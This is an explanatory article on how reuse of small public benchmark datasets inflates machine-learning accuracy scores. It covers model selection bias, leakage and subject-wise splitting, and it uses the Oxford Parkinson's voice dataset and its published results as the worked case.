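# Reuse of small public benchmark datasets and the inflated scores it produces

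## How models are scored on a shared dataset

A benchmark dataset is a fixed set of labelled examples on which many studies score their models. In machine learning, where a program derives a rule for prediction from past examples, benchmarks let researchers compare their methods on the same data. Some popular benchmarks are very small. One widely used medical benchmark contains 195 voice recordings from about 31 people, some with Parkinson's disease and some without.

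Published accuracies on a small, heavily used dataset tend to be higher than the same models would achieve on new people. This can happen without any dishonesty, when many teams repeat ordinary steps in building and scoring models on the same few people.

### Training data, test data and cross-validation

In an invented example, a sleep clinic examines 40 people, 20 with sleep apnoea and 20 without, and records each person's age, weight, neck circumference and loud snores per hour. These four numbers are the features, and the diagnosis is the label that a model has to predict. A researcher picks a simple algorithm called nearest neighbours, which classifies a new person by finding the few people in its stored data with the most similar features and taking a majority vote of their diagnoses.

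The stored examples are the training data. Scoring the model on those same 40 people would be nearly useless, because with a single neighbour the program would match each person to their own record and get all 40 right, however it did on a forty-first. So researchers keep some examples out of training and use them as test data, to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. In *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, Raschka (2018) describes the usual split, with two thirds of the examples for training and one third for testing, and warns that the researcher should use the test part only once.

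With 40 people, that split leaves 13 for the test, so one more or one fewer correct prediction changes the accuracy by almost eight percentage points. Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher randomly divides the data into k parts, or folds, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. With five folds of eight people, the clinic's model might get 6, 7, 5, 7 and 6 right, for a total of 31 of 40, or 77.5%. Each person's data is used for testing exactly once, on a model trained without it.

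Cross-validation done this way, with a model fixed in advance and properly separated data, does not inflate the score. Cawley and Talbot (2010) point out in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that the average over the folds slightly underestimates the performance of a model trained on the whole sample. This is because each fold's model has fewer examples to learn from, 32 people instead of 40 in the clinic's case.

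### Model selection and optimistic bias

Researchers rarely fix the model in advance. The clinic's researcher has to choose how many neighbours to use for each prediction. This number is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher chooses, unlike the ordinary parameters that an algorithm fits to the training data. The researcher also has to choose the algorithm and which features to include, since age may add more noise than useful information. Choosing among features, algorithms or settings by comparing their scores is called model selection.

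Suppose the researcher tries one, three, five and seven neighbours, each with all four features and again without age, for a total of eight versions. In cross-validation, the versions get between 28 and 33 correct out of 40. The best uses five neighbours and leaves out age, and the researcher reports its score of 33 out of 40, or 82.5%.

The model's true performance is the share of correct answers it would give across the whole population of such patients, most of whom the clinic has never examined. Nobody can observe this number directly. The estimated performance is the model's score on the data at hand. If all eight versions have a true accuracy of 75%, the differences between their scores come entirely from which 40 people happened to visit the clinic, and the reported figure is 7.5 points too high.

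A single score can miss by that much through bad luck alone, in either direction. Optimistic bias is the average amount by which the reported score exceeds the true performance, taken over many imagined repetitions of the whole procedure with fresh samples of people:

$$\text{optimistic bias} = E[\text{reported score} - \text{true performance}]$$

If a model version is chosen before testing, its score may be too high or too low, but these errors roughly cancel on average. The best score among eight versions is too high on average, because a version with a lucky score is more likely to come first.

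A score can be good enough for ranking models without being an accurate estimate of their performance. Raschka gives the example of three models with estimated accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. If every estimate drops by ten points, the order stays the same and the researcher still picks the right model, but the lowered figure shouldn't be reported as its accuracy. After model selection, scores are too high, and the selected model's score is the most inflated. Cawley and Talbot found that overfitting the selection to one sample often had effects about as large as the differences between learning algorithms, which most comparison papers are meant to measure. They recommend repeating the selection within the training data of each split, a procedure called nested cross-validation.

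Noisy selection also leads researchers to pick worse models. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried 100 settings per algorithm on most of the 36 tabular datasets in the TabZilla benchmark. Choosing the setting by five-fold cross-validation almost always led to better test results than choosing it on a single held-out part of the data, and the gain appeared larger on the smaller datasets.

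### How far chance moves a score

The number of test examples sets a floor under the uncertainty. If a model has true accuracy p, and the n test examples are independent of one another, each prediction behaves like the toss of a coin that comes up "correct" with probability p. The number of correct answers then has variance np(1−p). Dividing the count by n to get an accuracy, and taking the square root of the variance, gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

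$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For a model whose true accuracy is 80%, the formula gives:

| Test examples (n) | Standard error | Range of about 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 7.2 points | 66% to 94% |
| 310 | 2.3 points | 75.5% to 84.5% |
| 3,100 | 0.7 points | 78.6% to 81.4% |

With 31 people, two papers could plausibly report 74% and 87% for equally good models. Ten times as many people would narrow the range of likely scores only by a factor of about three. A wider range also allows a larger gain by luck from testing many versions of a model and picking the best score. That gain can be large when chance moves scores by seven points, but it is small when chance moves them by less than one point.

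The n in the formula counts independent examples. Recordings of the same person resemble each other, so 195 recordings from 31 people carry less information than 195 recordings from different people, and the effective n may be much closer to 31.

In cross-validation, the fold scores are not independent, because the training sets of different folds overlap and each test fold serves as training data in all the other rounds. A researcher who treats the scores as independent will understate the uncertainty. Zeng, Li and colleagues checked how often this happens in journals with an impact factor of at least 15, in their May 2026 preprint *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*. Of 210 studies that described their test of fold scores clearly enough to judge, 204 (97%) had used one that assumes independence. In simulations of ten-fold cross-validation, such tests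 showed a significant difference between equally good models 19% of the time on average, when the nominal rate was 5%. Of 1,875 studies that compared models, 54% did not clearly report any statistical test or confidence interval for the comparison.

### Why researchers reuse small public datasets

Researchers mostly download existing datasets, often from the same place, rather than collect data from more people to narrow these wide error bars. David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, started the UCI Machine Learning Repository as an ftp archive in 1987 so that researchers could test learning algorithms on a common stock of datasets. It now holds 690 datasets. Popular ones include Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers that dates from 1936, and a collection of heart disease records from four hospitals or regions. By the university's own count, the archive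 had been cited more than 38,000 times since 1998, and users downloaded datasets from it an estimated 2 million times in 2018 (UCI, 2019).

Small public datasets are free and convenient to use. Someone has already turned the raw material, such as voice recordings or blood samples, into a table with one row per example and one column per feature, so a researcher doesn't need a clinic or skill in signal processing. Most models train on a few hundred rows in seconds on a laptop, and earlier papers provide scores to beat. In *On Comparing Classifiers*, Salzberg (1997) named this ease of comparison as a strength of the repository but warned against relying on it too heavily. An earlier survey that Salzberg cites found as many as 75 different published accuracy figures for a single dataset.

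Habit and prestige also lead researchers to reuse datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, observe that building a dataset takes time and labour that poorer institutions may not have, and that a score on a recognised benchmark lends a new method legitimacy. They also measured how concentrated dataset use had become in 26,691 papers across 133 research tasks. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the papers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. It rose between 2015 and 2020, and the median for a task was 0.60 by 2020. The study covers machine learning in general, including large collections of images and text, so it is evidence that researchers habitually reuse datasets, but not of the damage this does on small medical tables.

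In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) found that 37% of 148 surveyed papers used data from the UCI archive, and 23% used only UCI data, artificial data or both. In *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), who curate the archive, say that researchers now choose datasets already in the literature by default, even where other good ones exist.

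A ready-made dataset is convenient, but its columns are easy to misread when the people who made it aren't there to explain them. Longjohn and colleagues describe a popular UCI dataset on liver disorders whose last column only marked whether each row belonged to the training set or the test set. In many highly cited papers, researchers mistook that column for the diagnosis and trained their models to predict it.

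Comparing new methods with published scores can also mislead. Tschalzev and colleagues retuned a simple neural network on the TabZilla datasets, and it outperformed all 18 models in the published results, though its design was not new. Five studies had compared their own methods only with those published results, so part of the apparent progress may have been only better tuning.

### Four causes of inflated scores

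Even when researchers read every column correctly, scores on a reused dataset can be too high for four separate reasons:

- Leakage: information about the test data reaches the model during training or preparation, for instance when a researcher rescales each feature by its range in the whole dataset before splitting it, an example that Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, gives.
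- Selection within a study: a team tries many features, algorithms or settings on the same data and reports the winner's score as if it had tried only one.
- Adaptive reuse across studies: later teams borrow whatever scored well in earlier papers and test on the same data again, so that the test data have already influenced the design of models that their authors never scored before.
- Selective publication: teams with high scores publish while teams with low ones move on to something else, which leaves the lucky results in print.

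One dataset can have all four of these problems at once, and each needs its own remedy. Keeping all of a person's recordings on the same side of the split prevents one kind of leakage, but a team can still try fifty models and report the best. Nested cross-validation accounts for the choice among those fifty models, but it cannot correct for a set of features that the team took from an earlier paper on the same 31 people. No procedure within a single study can recover the low scores that other teams did not publish.

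## The Parkinson's voice dataset and its published scores

Parkinson's disease, a progressive disorder of the nervous system, impairs the voice to some degree in about 90% of patients. They may speak quietly or breathily, or struggle to hold a steady pitch. Recording a voice is cheap and doesn't require a clinic visit, so researchers hope to use recordings to detect the disease and follow its course. In June 2008, Max Little of the University of Oxford and colleagues donated a small table of voice measurements made for this purpose to the UCI archive.

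### What the file contains

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Oxford Parkinson's Disease Detection Dataset* (2008) covers 195 recordings of people holding the vowel "ah". Little, McSharry and colleagues (2009) describe the recording process in *Suitability of dysphonia measurements for telemonitoring of Parkinson's disease*. Each person sat in a sound-treated booth with a microphone eight centimetres from the lips and held the vowel about six times, for one to 36 seconds each time.

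The dataset is a table of 22 features that software computed from each recording, and it doesn't include the audio. Each row also gives the speaker's code and diagnosis.

| Group of features | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 3 | Average, highest and lowest pitch |
| Jitter | 5 | Variation in pitch between successive vibrations of the vocal folds |
| Shimmer | 6 | Variation in amplitude between successive vibrations |
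| Noise ratios | 2 | Noise relative to the tonal part of the voice |
| Complexity | 2 | How far the vibration departs from regular repetition |
| Fractal scaling | 1 | The character of the breath noise |
| Irregular pitch changes | 3 | Pitch variation beyond what is normal in a healthy voice |

Patients made 147 of the recordings and healthy people made 48. Sources agree that there were 8 healthy people but disagree on the number of patients. The documentation gives 23 patients, for a total of 31 people, and Little and colleagues list the same 31 in their 2009 table of participants. Two later papers count 24 patients: *Detecting Parkinson's disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* (Vaiciukynas, Verikas and colleagues, 2017) and *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019). Chaibub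 Neto's team had to sort the rows by speaker because their analysis shuffled the diagnoses one person at a time, and they found six or seven recordings for each of 32 people. The file probably includes one patient who is missing from the 2009 table.

Anyone with the original file can use the speaker codes to check how many people were recorded, but some copies lack these codes. The version on OpenML, a site where researchers share datasets and results, contains only the 22 features and the diagnosis. Fanatirashidi (2025) removed patient identifiers as non-informative before posting another copy, *Parkinson’s UCI data set*. Researchers who use these copies cannot keep each person's recordings together when splitting the data.

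The two groups also differ in sex and age. In the table of participants, 16 of the 23 patients are men, compared with 3 of the 8 healthy people. The patients are about 68 years old on average and the healthy people about 60. A model could therefore gain some accuracy by telling men's voices from women's, without detecting Parkinson's. Little and colleagues left absolute pitch out of their analysis partly because it depends on sex, but the public file includes it, and many later teams used all 22 features.

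### The 2009 result and how its authors validated it

Little and colleagues wanted to know which voice measures best separate patients from healthy people. They started with 17 of the 22 features in the file, leaving out the three pitch values and two of the measures of irregular pitch change. Where two measures had a correlation above 0.95, they dropped one, which left 10. They then tried all 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations of one or more of these measures.

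For each combination of measures, they trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that fits the boundary that best separates two groups of points. The boundary could be curved, and they set the algorithm's two hyperparameters by searching exhaustively over a range of values. The best combination had four measures and classified 91.4% of recordings correctly (95% confidence interval ±4.4 percentage points). One of the four was pitch period entropy, which the same paper introduced. To compute it, software converts the pitch to semitones, filters out the smooth variation of a healthy voice, and calculates how disordered the remainder is. Using this measure alone, they classified 85.6% of recordings correctly.

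Little and colleagues validated these figures by bootstrap resampling with 50 replicates. In a bootstrap, a researcher randomly draws as many rows as the dataset has, with replacement, so some rows come up several times and more than a third are left out. The researcher trains a model on the draw, usually tests it on the left-out rows, and repeats the process with a new draw. Little and colleagues do not specify whether they drew recordings individually or kept all of a person's recordings together, or whether they tested each model only on left-out recordings.

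They kept no separate test set. They chose the combination with the best bootstrap score and reported that same score as its accuracy, as the researcher at the invented sleep clinic did with the best of eight versions. They had also rescaled each measure beforehand using all 195 recordings, which is a mild form of leakage.

The search over subsets made little difference to the headline accuracy, though, because a model with all 10 measures scored 90.6%. The paper also used the scores mainly to rank measures, which takes less precision than estimating how well a test would work in a clinic. It gave 75.4%, the share of recordings that came from patients, as the accuracy that any useful model has to beat, and it suggested testing the measures on recordings from more ordinary surroundings.

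### Seventeen years of rising scores

By March 2026, other publications had cited Little and colleagues 772 times, according to the database SciVal. Many later teams treated 91.4% as the score to beat. *An Efficient Diagnosis System for Parkinson's Disease Using Kernel-Based Extreme Learning Machine* (Ma, Ouyang and colleagues, 2014) lists earlier results for comparison with its own. On that list, the highest score rose to 92.9% with Das (2010), 93.1% with Guo, Bhattacharya and Kharma (2010), 93.47% with Li, Liu and Hu (2011) and 97.93% with Polat (2012). Ma and colleagues reported 99.49%.

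The table below gives the results from Ma and colleagues' list that have dates, with each new high in bold. It omits one study that they included by mistake, which used recordings of people walking.

| Year | Method | Validation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Support vector machine, best four measures | Bootstrap, 50 replicates | **91.4%** |
| 2009 | Dirichlet process mixtures | 5-fold cross-validation | 87.7% |
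| 2010 | Neural network | Single held-out part | **92.9%** |
| 2010 | Mutual information and support vector machine | Bootstrap, 50 replicates | 92.75% |
| 2010 | Relevance vector machines | 10-fold cross-validation | 89.47% |
| 2010 | Genetic programming | 10-fold cross-validation | **93.1%** |
| 2011 | Fuzzy entropy and similarity classifier | Single held-out part | 85.03% |
| 2011 | Rotation forest | 10-fold cross-validation | 87.1% |
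| 2011 | Fuzzy transformation and support vector machine | Single held-out part | **93.47%** |
| 2011 | Parallel neural network | Single held-out part | 91.2% |
| 2012 | Feature weighting and nearest neighbours | Half held out | **97.93%** |
| 2013 | Principal components and fuzzy nearest neighbours | 10-fold cross-validation | 96.07% |
| 2013 | Particle swarm and fuzzy nearest neighbours | 10-fold cross-validation | 97.47% |
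| 2014 | Feature weighting and kernel extreme learning machine | 10-fold cross-validation | **99.49%** |

Five of the twelve results between the first row and the last are lower than 91.4%. Ma and colleagues also list an undated study by Spadoto and colleagues, whose three methods scored 84.01%, 84.01% and 73.53%, the last of which is worse than labelling every recording Parkinsonian. Four of the five lower results in the table come from papers whose titles name a general method and do not mention Parkinson's, while all four scores above 96% come from papers about diagnosing the disease. A team that tests a general algorithm on several datasets can publish a mediocre result on one of them, whereas a team whose whole paper is about this dataset has more reason to keep adjusting the model, or to drop the project if the score stays low. With so few papers, this pattern is only suggestive.

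The smooth climb in scores is also partly due to which papers Ma and colleagues listed. Vaiciukynas and colleagues cite three papers that reached 100% on the same data: Revett, Gorunescu and Mohamed (2009), Ramani and Sivagami (2011), and Hariharan, Polat and Sindhu (2014). The first came out in the same year as Little and colleagues' paper, and the first two came out years before Ma and colleagues presented 99.49% as the highest accuracy so far.

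The top scores differ by only a few recordings. Ma and colleagues classified 194 of 195 recordings correctly. Polat's 97.93%, with half the data held out, corresponds to about two mistakes in 97 recordings. The validation methods in the table also differ, so a gap of a point or two may come from how the teams split the data.

### How Ma and colleagues reached 99.49%

Their classifier was a kernel extreme learning machine, a type of neural network that trains very quickly. It scored 95.89% with the original features and 99.49% with weighted ones. To weight each feature, they found a centre around which its values cluster, divided the feature's mean by that centre, and multiplied the feature by the result. Polat had used a similar weighting, with a different clustering method, in the 2012 paper.

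They weighted the whole dataset before splitting it for cross-validation, so the test recordings helped determine the weights. They also list the centres separately for healthy people and for patients, which suggests that they may have used the diagnoses in the calculation. If so, nobody could use the method to diagnose a new person, because they would need to know the diagnosis to weight the recording.

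Model selection added to the problem. The authors compared four versions of the classifier's kernel, the function that measures how similar two recordings are. They used cross-validated accuracy to choose two hyperparameters from a 31 by 31 grid (961 combinations). They then reported cross-validated accuracy as the result, without testing on data kept out of the selection.

Even the description of the validation is doubtful. Ma and colleagues write that they averaged ten runs of 10-fold cross-validation, but they report a mean of 99.49%, a standard deviation of 1.15 points and a minimum of 97.44%. A single run of 5-fold cross-validation, with 39 recordings per fold, would give exactly these figures if it misclassified one recording in total.

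Vaiciukynas and colleagues include both this paper and that of Little and colleagues among those that do not report whether they kept each person's recordings together in either the training set or the test set. They suspect that scores on the dataset are high because the same people's recordings appear in both sets, so a model can do well by recognising voices from its training data.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

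Researchers still use the dataset regularly. *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson’s Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches* (Sedigh Malekroodi, Lee and Yi, 2025) reviews 69 studies published since 2020, 14 of which appear to have used it. Recent scores on the dataset include 98.97%, 99.11% and two of 100%. One of the models that scored 100%, by Ali and colleagues, scored 96.42% on a Turkish dataset of 252 people. The reviewers warn that such scores often come from small, uniform datasets without external validation (testing a finished model on people whose data was collected separately). Only nine of the 69 studies tested their models on independent datasets.

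*An interpretable and balanced machine learning framework for Parkinson’s disease prediction* (October 2025) uses the same 195 recordings. *Toward Interpretable Voice-Based Parkinson’s Disease Screening* (2026) also uses them, searching over features and classifiers together, but its cross-validation groups the recordings by person.

### What eight healthy people can show

A rule that labels every recording Parkinsonian, without using any voice measurements, gets 147 of 195 right, or 75.4%. Accuracy is therefore a poor summary when one group is much larger than the other. It helps to look separately at sensitivity, the share of patients classified correctly, and specificity, the share of healthy people classified correctly. Their average is the balanced accuracy. This rule has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

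Specificity on this dataset depends entirely on 8 people. Suppose a model classifies 7 of them correctly, for a specificity of 87.5%. The usual standard error is unreliable for so few people. Had the model got all 8 right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as if 8 people could prove that a test never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from the supposed true rate and not from the observed one. Solving for the two ends gives

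$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed share, n the number of people and z = 1.96. With p̂ = 7/8 and n = 8, the interval runs from 53% to 98%. The true specificity could be excellent, or the model could be wrongly flagging almost half of all healthy people. With all 8 correct, the interval is still 68% to 100%, so a perfect result is compatible with a false alarm for nearly one healthy person in three.

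Counting the 48 healthy recordings as 48 people gives a narrower range, 75% to 94% for 42 correct (also 87.5%), but recordings of the same person are not independent. None of these intervals accounts for model selection either.

### Scores on larger groups of people

The Parkinson's Voice Initiative asked volunteers in seven countries to phone in and say "aaah" for as long and as steadily as they could. Arora and Tsanas (2021), in *Assessing Parkinson's Disease at Scale Using Telephone-Recorded Speech*, analysed the American calls, 11,942 usable recordings from 1,078 people with Parkinson's and 5,453 without. They computed 304 measures for each recording, selected 27 and trained a support vector machine, the same type of algorithm as in the 2009 paper. The balanced accuracy was 67.3% in 10-fold cross-validation on 3,000 recordings, half of them from patients, and 66.3% on the 8,942 recordings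 they had set aside. The 2009 paper's best model had a balanced accuracy of 91.7% (sensitivity 91.1%, specificity 92.3%).

Arora and Tsanas call their result very modest. Tsanas and others had earlier reported more than 98% on a similar task, using recordings of 33 patients and 10 healthy people. Arora and Tsanas attribute the drop to data quality. Volunteers called from their noisy homes on a variety of devices, and no clinician checked the diagnoses they reported. A telephone line also carries nothing above 4 kHz, while some of the most successful measures use frequencies between 2.5 and 10 kHz.

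Other aspects of the study would inflate its score. The healthy volunteers were 49 years old on average and the patients 63, so a model could score higher by using signs of age in the voice. Arora and Tsanas also chose the 3,000 recordings at random, without regard to who made them, so some people probably had recordings in both that sample and the part set aside.

The score can rise when a tool uses more information than a vowel sound. *Remote AI Screening for Parkinson's Disease* (2025) introduces PARK, a web-based tool that analyses speech, facial expression and movement through a webcam. Its accuracy was between 80.2% and 80.6% on three independent test sets with 389 people in total.

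A Lithuanian study comes closer to the conditions of the UCI recordings. Vaiciukynas and colleagues recorded 64 patients and 35 healthy people in a sound-proof booth, using a professional microphone and a smartphone at the same time. Each person held the vowel "ah" three times and read a short sentence. The team computed 18 sets of features, many containing far more than the UCI dataset's 22 features, and trained random forests, which combine the votes of thousands of decision trees. They kept each person's recordings together, so that no tree classified anyone whose recordings had been used to build it.

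The published results are equal error rates. The model gives each recording a score, and the researcher sets a threshold above which the recording counts as Parkinsonian. The equal error rate is the share of patients the model misses at the threshold where it flags the same share of healthy people. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the balanced accuracy at that threshold. When all the feature sets from both the vowel and the sentence were combined, the rate was 19.3% for the professional microphone and 23.0% for the phone. Individual feature sets did worse, with rates up to 43% for the vowel on the phone.

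The results for the vowel alone, with all 18 feature sets combined, can be compared with the other studies:

| Study | People | Recording | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little and colleagues | 31 | Booth, professional microphone | 91.7% |
| Vaiciukynas and colleagues | 98 or 99 | Booth, professional microphone | 79% |
| Vaiciukynas and colleagues | 99 | Booth, smartphone | 67% |
| Arora and Tsanas | 6,531 | Home, telephone line | 66% to 67% |

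In the Lithuanian study, the same people made the same sounds into both devices, so the equipment explains almost all of the 12-point difference between 79% and 67%. If a telephone line lowers the score about as much as a smartphone's microphone does, recording quality could account for roughly half of the gap between the 2009 result and the Parkinson's Voice Initiative's result.

The other half, about 13 points, is the difference between two studies that both recorded the same vowel in a booth with good microphones. Optimistic bias probably explains part of this difference, but the two teams also used different measures and algorithms and recorded different patients. The smaller study had only 8 healthy people, so chance alone could explain several points.

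## When recordings of one person fall in both training and test data

Each person in the Oxford dataset held the same vowel about six times, giving 195 recordings in total. For cross-validation, a record-wise split assigns each recording to the training or test data at random, regardless of speaker, while a subject-wise split puts all of a person's recordings in either the training or the test data.

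With a record-wise split into ten folds, a test recording typically has four or five other recordings of the same speaker in the training data. A model can then classify it correctly by matching the voice, even if it has learned nothing about Parkinson's disease. This leakage inflates the score even when a team tests only one model, fixed in advance, so it is a separate problem from trying many models and reporting the best.

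### How recognising a speaker passes for diagnosis

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the mechanism with an invented example. One healthy person always walks at 1.0 metres per second and another at 0.4, while one person with Parkinson's always walks at 0.6 and another at 0.2. A program has ten recordings of each person and must diagnose them from speed alone.

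If the researchers hold out all ten of a person's recordings, the program's accuracy is roughly 50%, according to Saeb and colleagues. A nearest-neighbour program would get all four people wrong, because each person's closest match in speed has the opposite diagnosis. If the researchers hold out single recordings instead, the same program is right every time. A test recording at 0.4 metres per second matches training recordings at exactly that speed, all labelled "healthy", and the program copies the label.

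A voice can identify its speaker, though not perfectly. Pitch and breathiness differ between people for many reasons unrelated to Parkinson's, and they vary less between one person's repeated "ah" sounds. Since a person's diagnosis is the same on every row, anything that identifies the speaker also reveals the diagnosis. Deleting the speaker codes from the file doesn't help, because the model can use the voice measurements instead.

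A model can recognise individuals very easily. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* trained classifiers on record-wise splits to predict which participant had made each movement, and they were 100% accurate.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues measured how far recognising speakers can, by itself, raise a diagnostic score. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, keeping one label for all of each person's recordings. This removed any link between voice and disease, but a model could still predict the labels by recognising the speaker. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen recording labelled Parkinsonian a higher score than a randomly chosen one labelled healthy. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

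*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) used only a random forest at its default settings, so model selection played no part. On the Oxford dataset, the AUCs with shuffled diagnoses still centred well above 0.5. The effect was stronger in mPower, a study in which volunteers recorded their voices on their own phones. For 22 men with at least 100 recordings each, the median AUC was 0.954 with shuffled diagnoses and the AUC was 0.952 with the real ones, so the apparently excellent diagnostic model had learned nothing detectable about the disease. The scores fell when the team included 42 and then 240 people, because more voices are harder to tell apart.

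### Results on the Oxford dataset

Sakar and Kursun (2010) raised this problem within two years of the dataset's release. They ranked the features by how much information each gave about the diagnosis, with a penalty for overlap between features, and trained a support vector machine on the top four. They tested it by leaving out all the recordings of one person, training on the other 31 people, and repeating this for each person. Accuracy was 81.53%, compared with 92.75% when they validated the same four features by bootstrap, as the 2009 paper had done. The 92.75% figure was one of the high scores that later papers listed for comparison.

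They calculated that about 93% of bootstrap draws contain at least one recording of every person. But shared speakers probably don't explain the whole 11-point difference. As they describe the bootstrap, they tested on all the original recordings, including those drawn for training, so many test recordings were exact copies of training recordings.

da Silva, Felix and colleagues (2024), in *Sobre a análise de sinais de voz*, made a cleaner comparison on the same dataset. According to Lobo, Felix and colleagues, in *Redução do Viés Intra-Sujeito na Classificação da Doença de Parkinson pela Voz*, the best model in that study classified 92.31% of recordings correctly when the team left out one recording at a time, and the best model with each person's recordings kept together scored 83.33%. The second model had a sensitivity of 94% but a specificity of only 52%, for a balanced accuracy of 73%.

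Both studies therefore put accuracy for new speakers in the low eighties, not far above the 75.4% obtained by labelling every recording Parkinsonian. Even 81.53% may be too high, since Sakar and Kursun chose their features and settings using all the data.

Sakar and Kursun also tested the four measures that had scored 91.4% in the 2009 paper, and got 65.13% when they left out whole individuals. That is below the 75.4% baseline, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they gave errors on healthy people three times the weight of errors on patients, which can lower overall accuracy when most recordings come from patients. They also used their own settings for the algorithm, so the result is stronger evidence against the four measures than against the exact 2009 model.

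### Comparisons on other voice data

In *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques* (2021), Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi tested which kind of cross-validation better predicts performance on new people. They used mPower recordings of people aged 40 or over, two per person, and matched the patients and healthy people by age and gender. They set aside a third of the data, with no person in both parts, and cross-validated two algorithms on the rest.

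For a support vector machine, three record-wise methods gave accuracies of 73.5% to 73.8%, and three subject-wise methods gave 62.3% to 63.1%. The record-wise scores were about 20 points higher than the accuracy on the people set aside, and the subject-wise scores were about 10 points higher, so the model's real accuracy was apparently little better than chance. The subject-wise scores may have been too high partly because the team had tuned the model's settings on the training data. For a random forest, the record-wise scores were off by more than 25 points and the subject-wise scores by about 3.

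Tougui and colleagues then repeated the experiment but chose the set-aside third by picking recordings at random. The record-wise scores were now within about two points of the results on the set-aside data. A separate test set does not reveal this leakage if it contains the same people as the training data.

A Brazilian team compared the two splits with five algorithms. Chagas, Lobo and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Impact of Voice Data Replication on Machine Learning Models*, used the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Parkinson Dataset with replicated acoustic features* (2019), which covers 40 patients and 40 healthy people with three recordings each. Its documentation warns users that the 240 rows are not independent. The team ran five-fold cross-validation both ways:

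| Algorithm | Record-wise accuracy | Subject-wise accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 82.50% | 72.08% | 10.4 points |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 76.25% | 66.67% | 9.6 points |
| Decision tree | 71.67% | 66.67% | 5.0 points |
| Support vector machine | 74.58% | 70.00% | 4.6 points |
| Naive Bayes | 83.33% | 82.92% | 0.4 points |

Nearest neighbours lost the most, as expected of a method that looks up similar recordings. Naive Bayes summarises each feature by its distribution in patients and in healthy people, so it can memorise little about individuals. But linear discriminant analysis also relies on group summaries and still lost almost ten points, so choosing a simple algorithm does not guarantee a small loss. With only 80 people, some of the variation between algorithms is probably due to chance.

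Lobo and colleagues also found a difference in a larger group, the Turkish dataset of 252 people, which again has three recordings of each person. Using 500 selected features and an algorithm that combines many decision trees, they got an accuracy of 91.14% when they treated the recordings as independent and 84.68% when they kept all of a person's recordings in either the training or the test data. Balanced accuracy fell further, from 84.45% to 74.95%.

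### How much information 195 recordings carry

A subject-wise split removes the leakage, but the Oxford dataset still covers only 31 people. To see how much the repeated recordings add, write a measurement from recording r of person s as

$$x_{sr} = \mu_s + e_{sr}$$

where μ is the person's own average and e is the variation from one recording to the next. The within-person correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people:

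$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If everyone contributes m recordings, for a total of n, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for n independent recordings. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent recordings that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

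The Oxford dataset has 195 recordings, about 6.3 per person. If the correlation between recordings of the same person is 0.8, an assumed value, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + 5.3 × 0.8 ≈ 5.2, so the 195 recordings provide about as much information as 37 independent ones.

| Within-person correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 195 |
| 0.2 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 53 |
| 0.8 | 37 |
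| 1 | 31 |

With a within-person correlation of 0.8, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 195 independent recordings. The 48 recordings of healthy people provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

For the standard error of an accuracy, the relevant correlation is between the model's successes and failures on recordings of the same person. Sakar and Kursun's test of the 2009 measures allows a rough estimate. Accuracy averaged 65.13%, with a standard deviation of 35.84 points across the 32 individuals. They took this spread as a sign that the model had memorised its training data, but it would also arise if the model tended to get all of a person's similar recordings right or all of them wrong. Dividing 35.84 by √32 gives a standard error of 6.3 points, about what 57 independent recordings would give, which implies a correlation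 of roughly 0.5. So 0.8 may be too high, though this estimate comes from one rather poor model.

### The 2017 exchange over how to split

Saeb and colleagues used an experiment, a simulation and a literature review to argue for subject-wise splits. Their paper started a debate in the journal *GigaScience* over whether such splits are always right.

In the experiment, a random forest used phone sensor data from 30 people to tell apart six activities, such as walking and sitting. The subject-wise error fell from 27% to 7% as the number of people in the training data grew, while the record-wise error stayed at about 2%. Everyone performed all six activities, so a person's identity alone could not reveal the label. The record-wise error was presumably lower because the model had trained on data showing how each person in the test set walks or sits.

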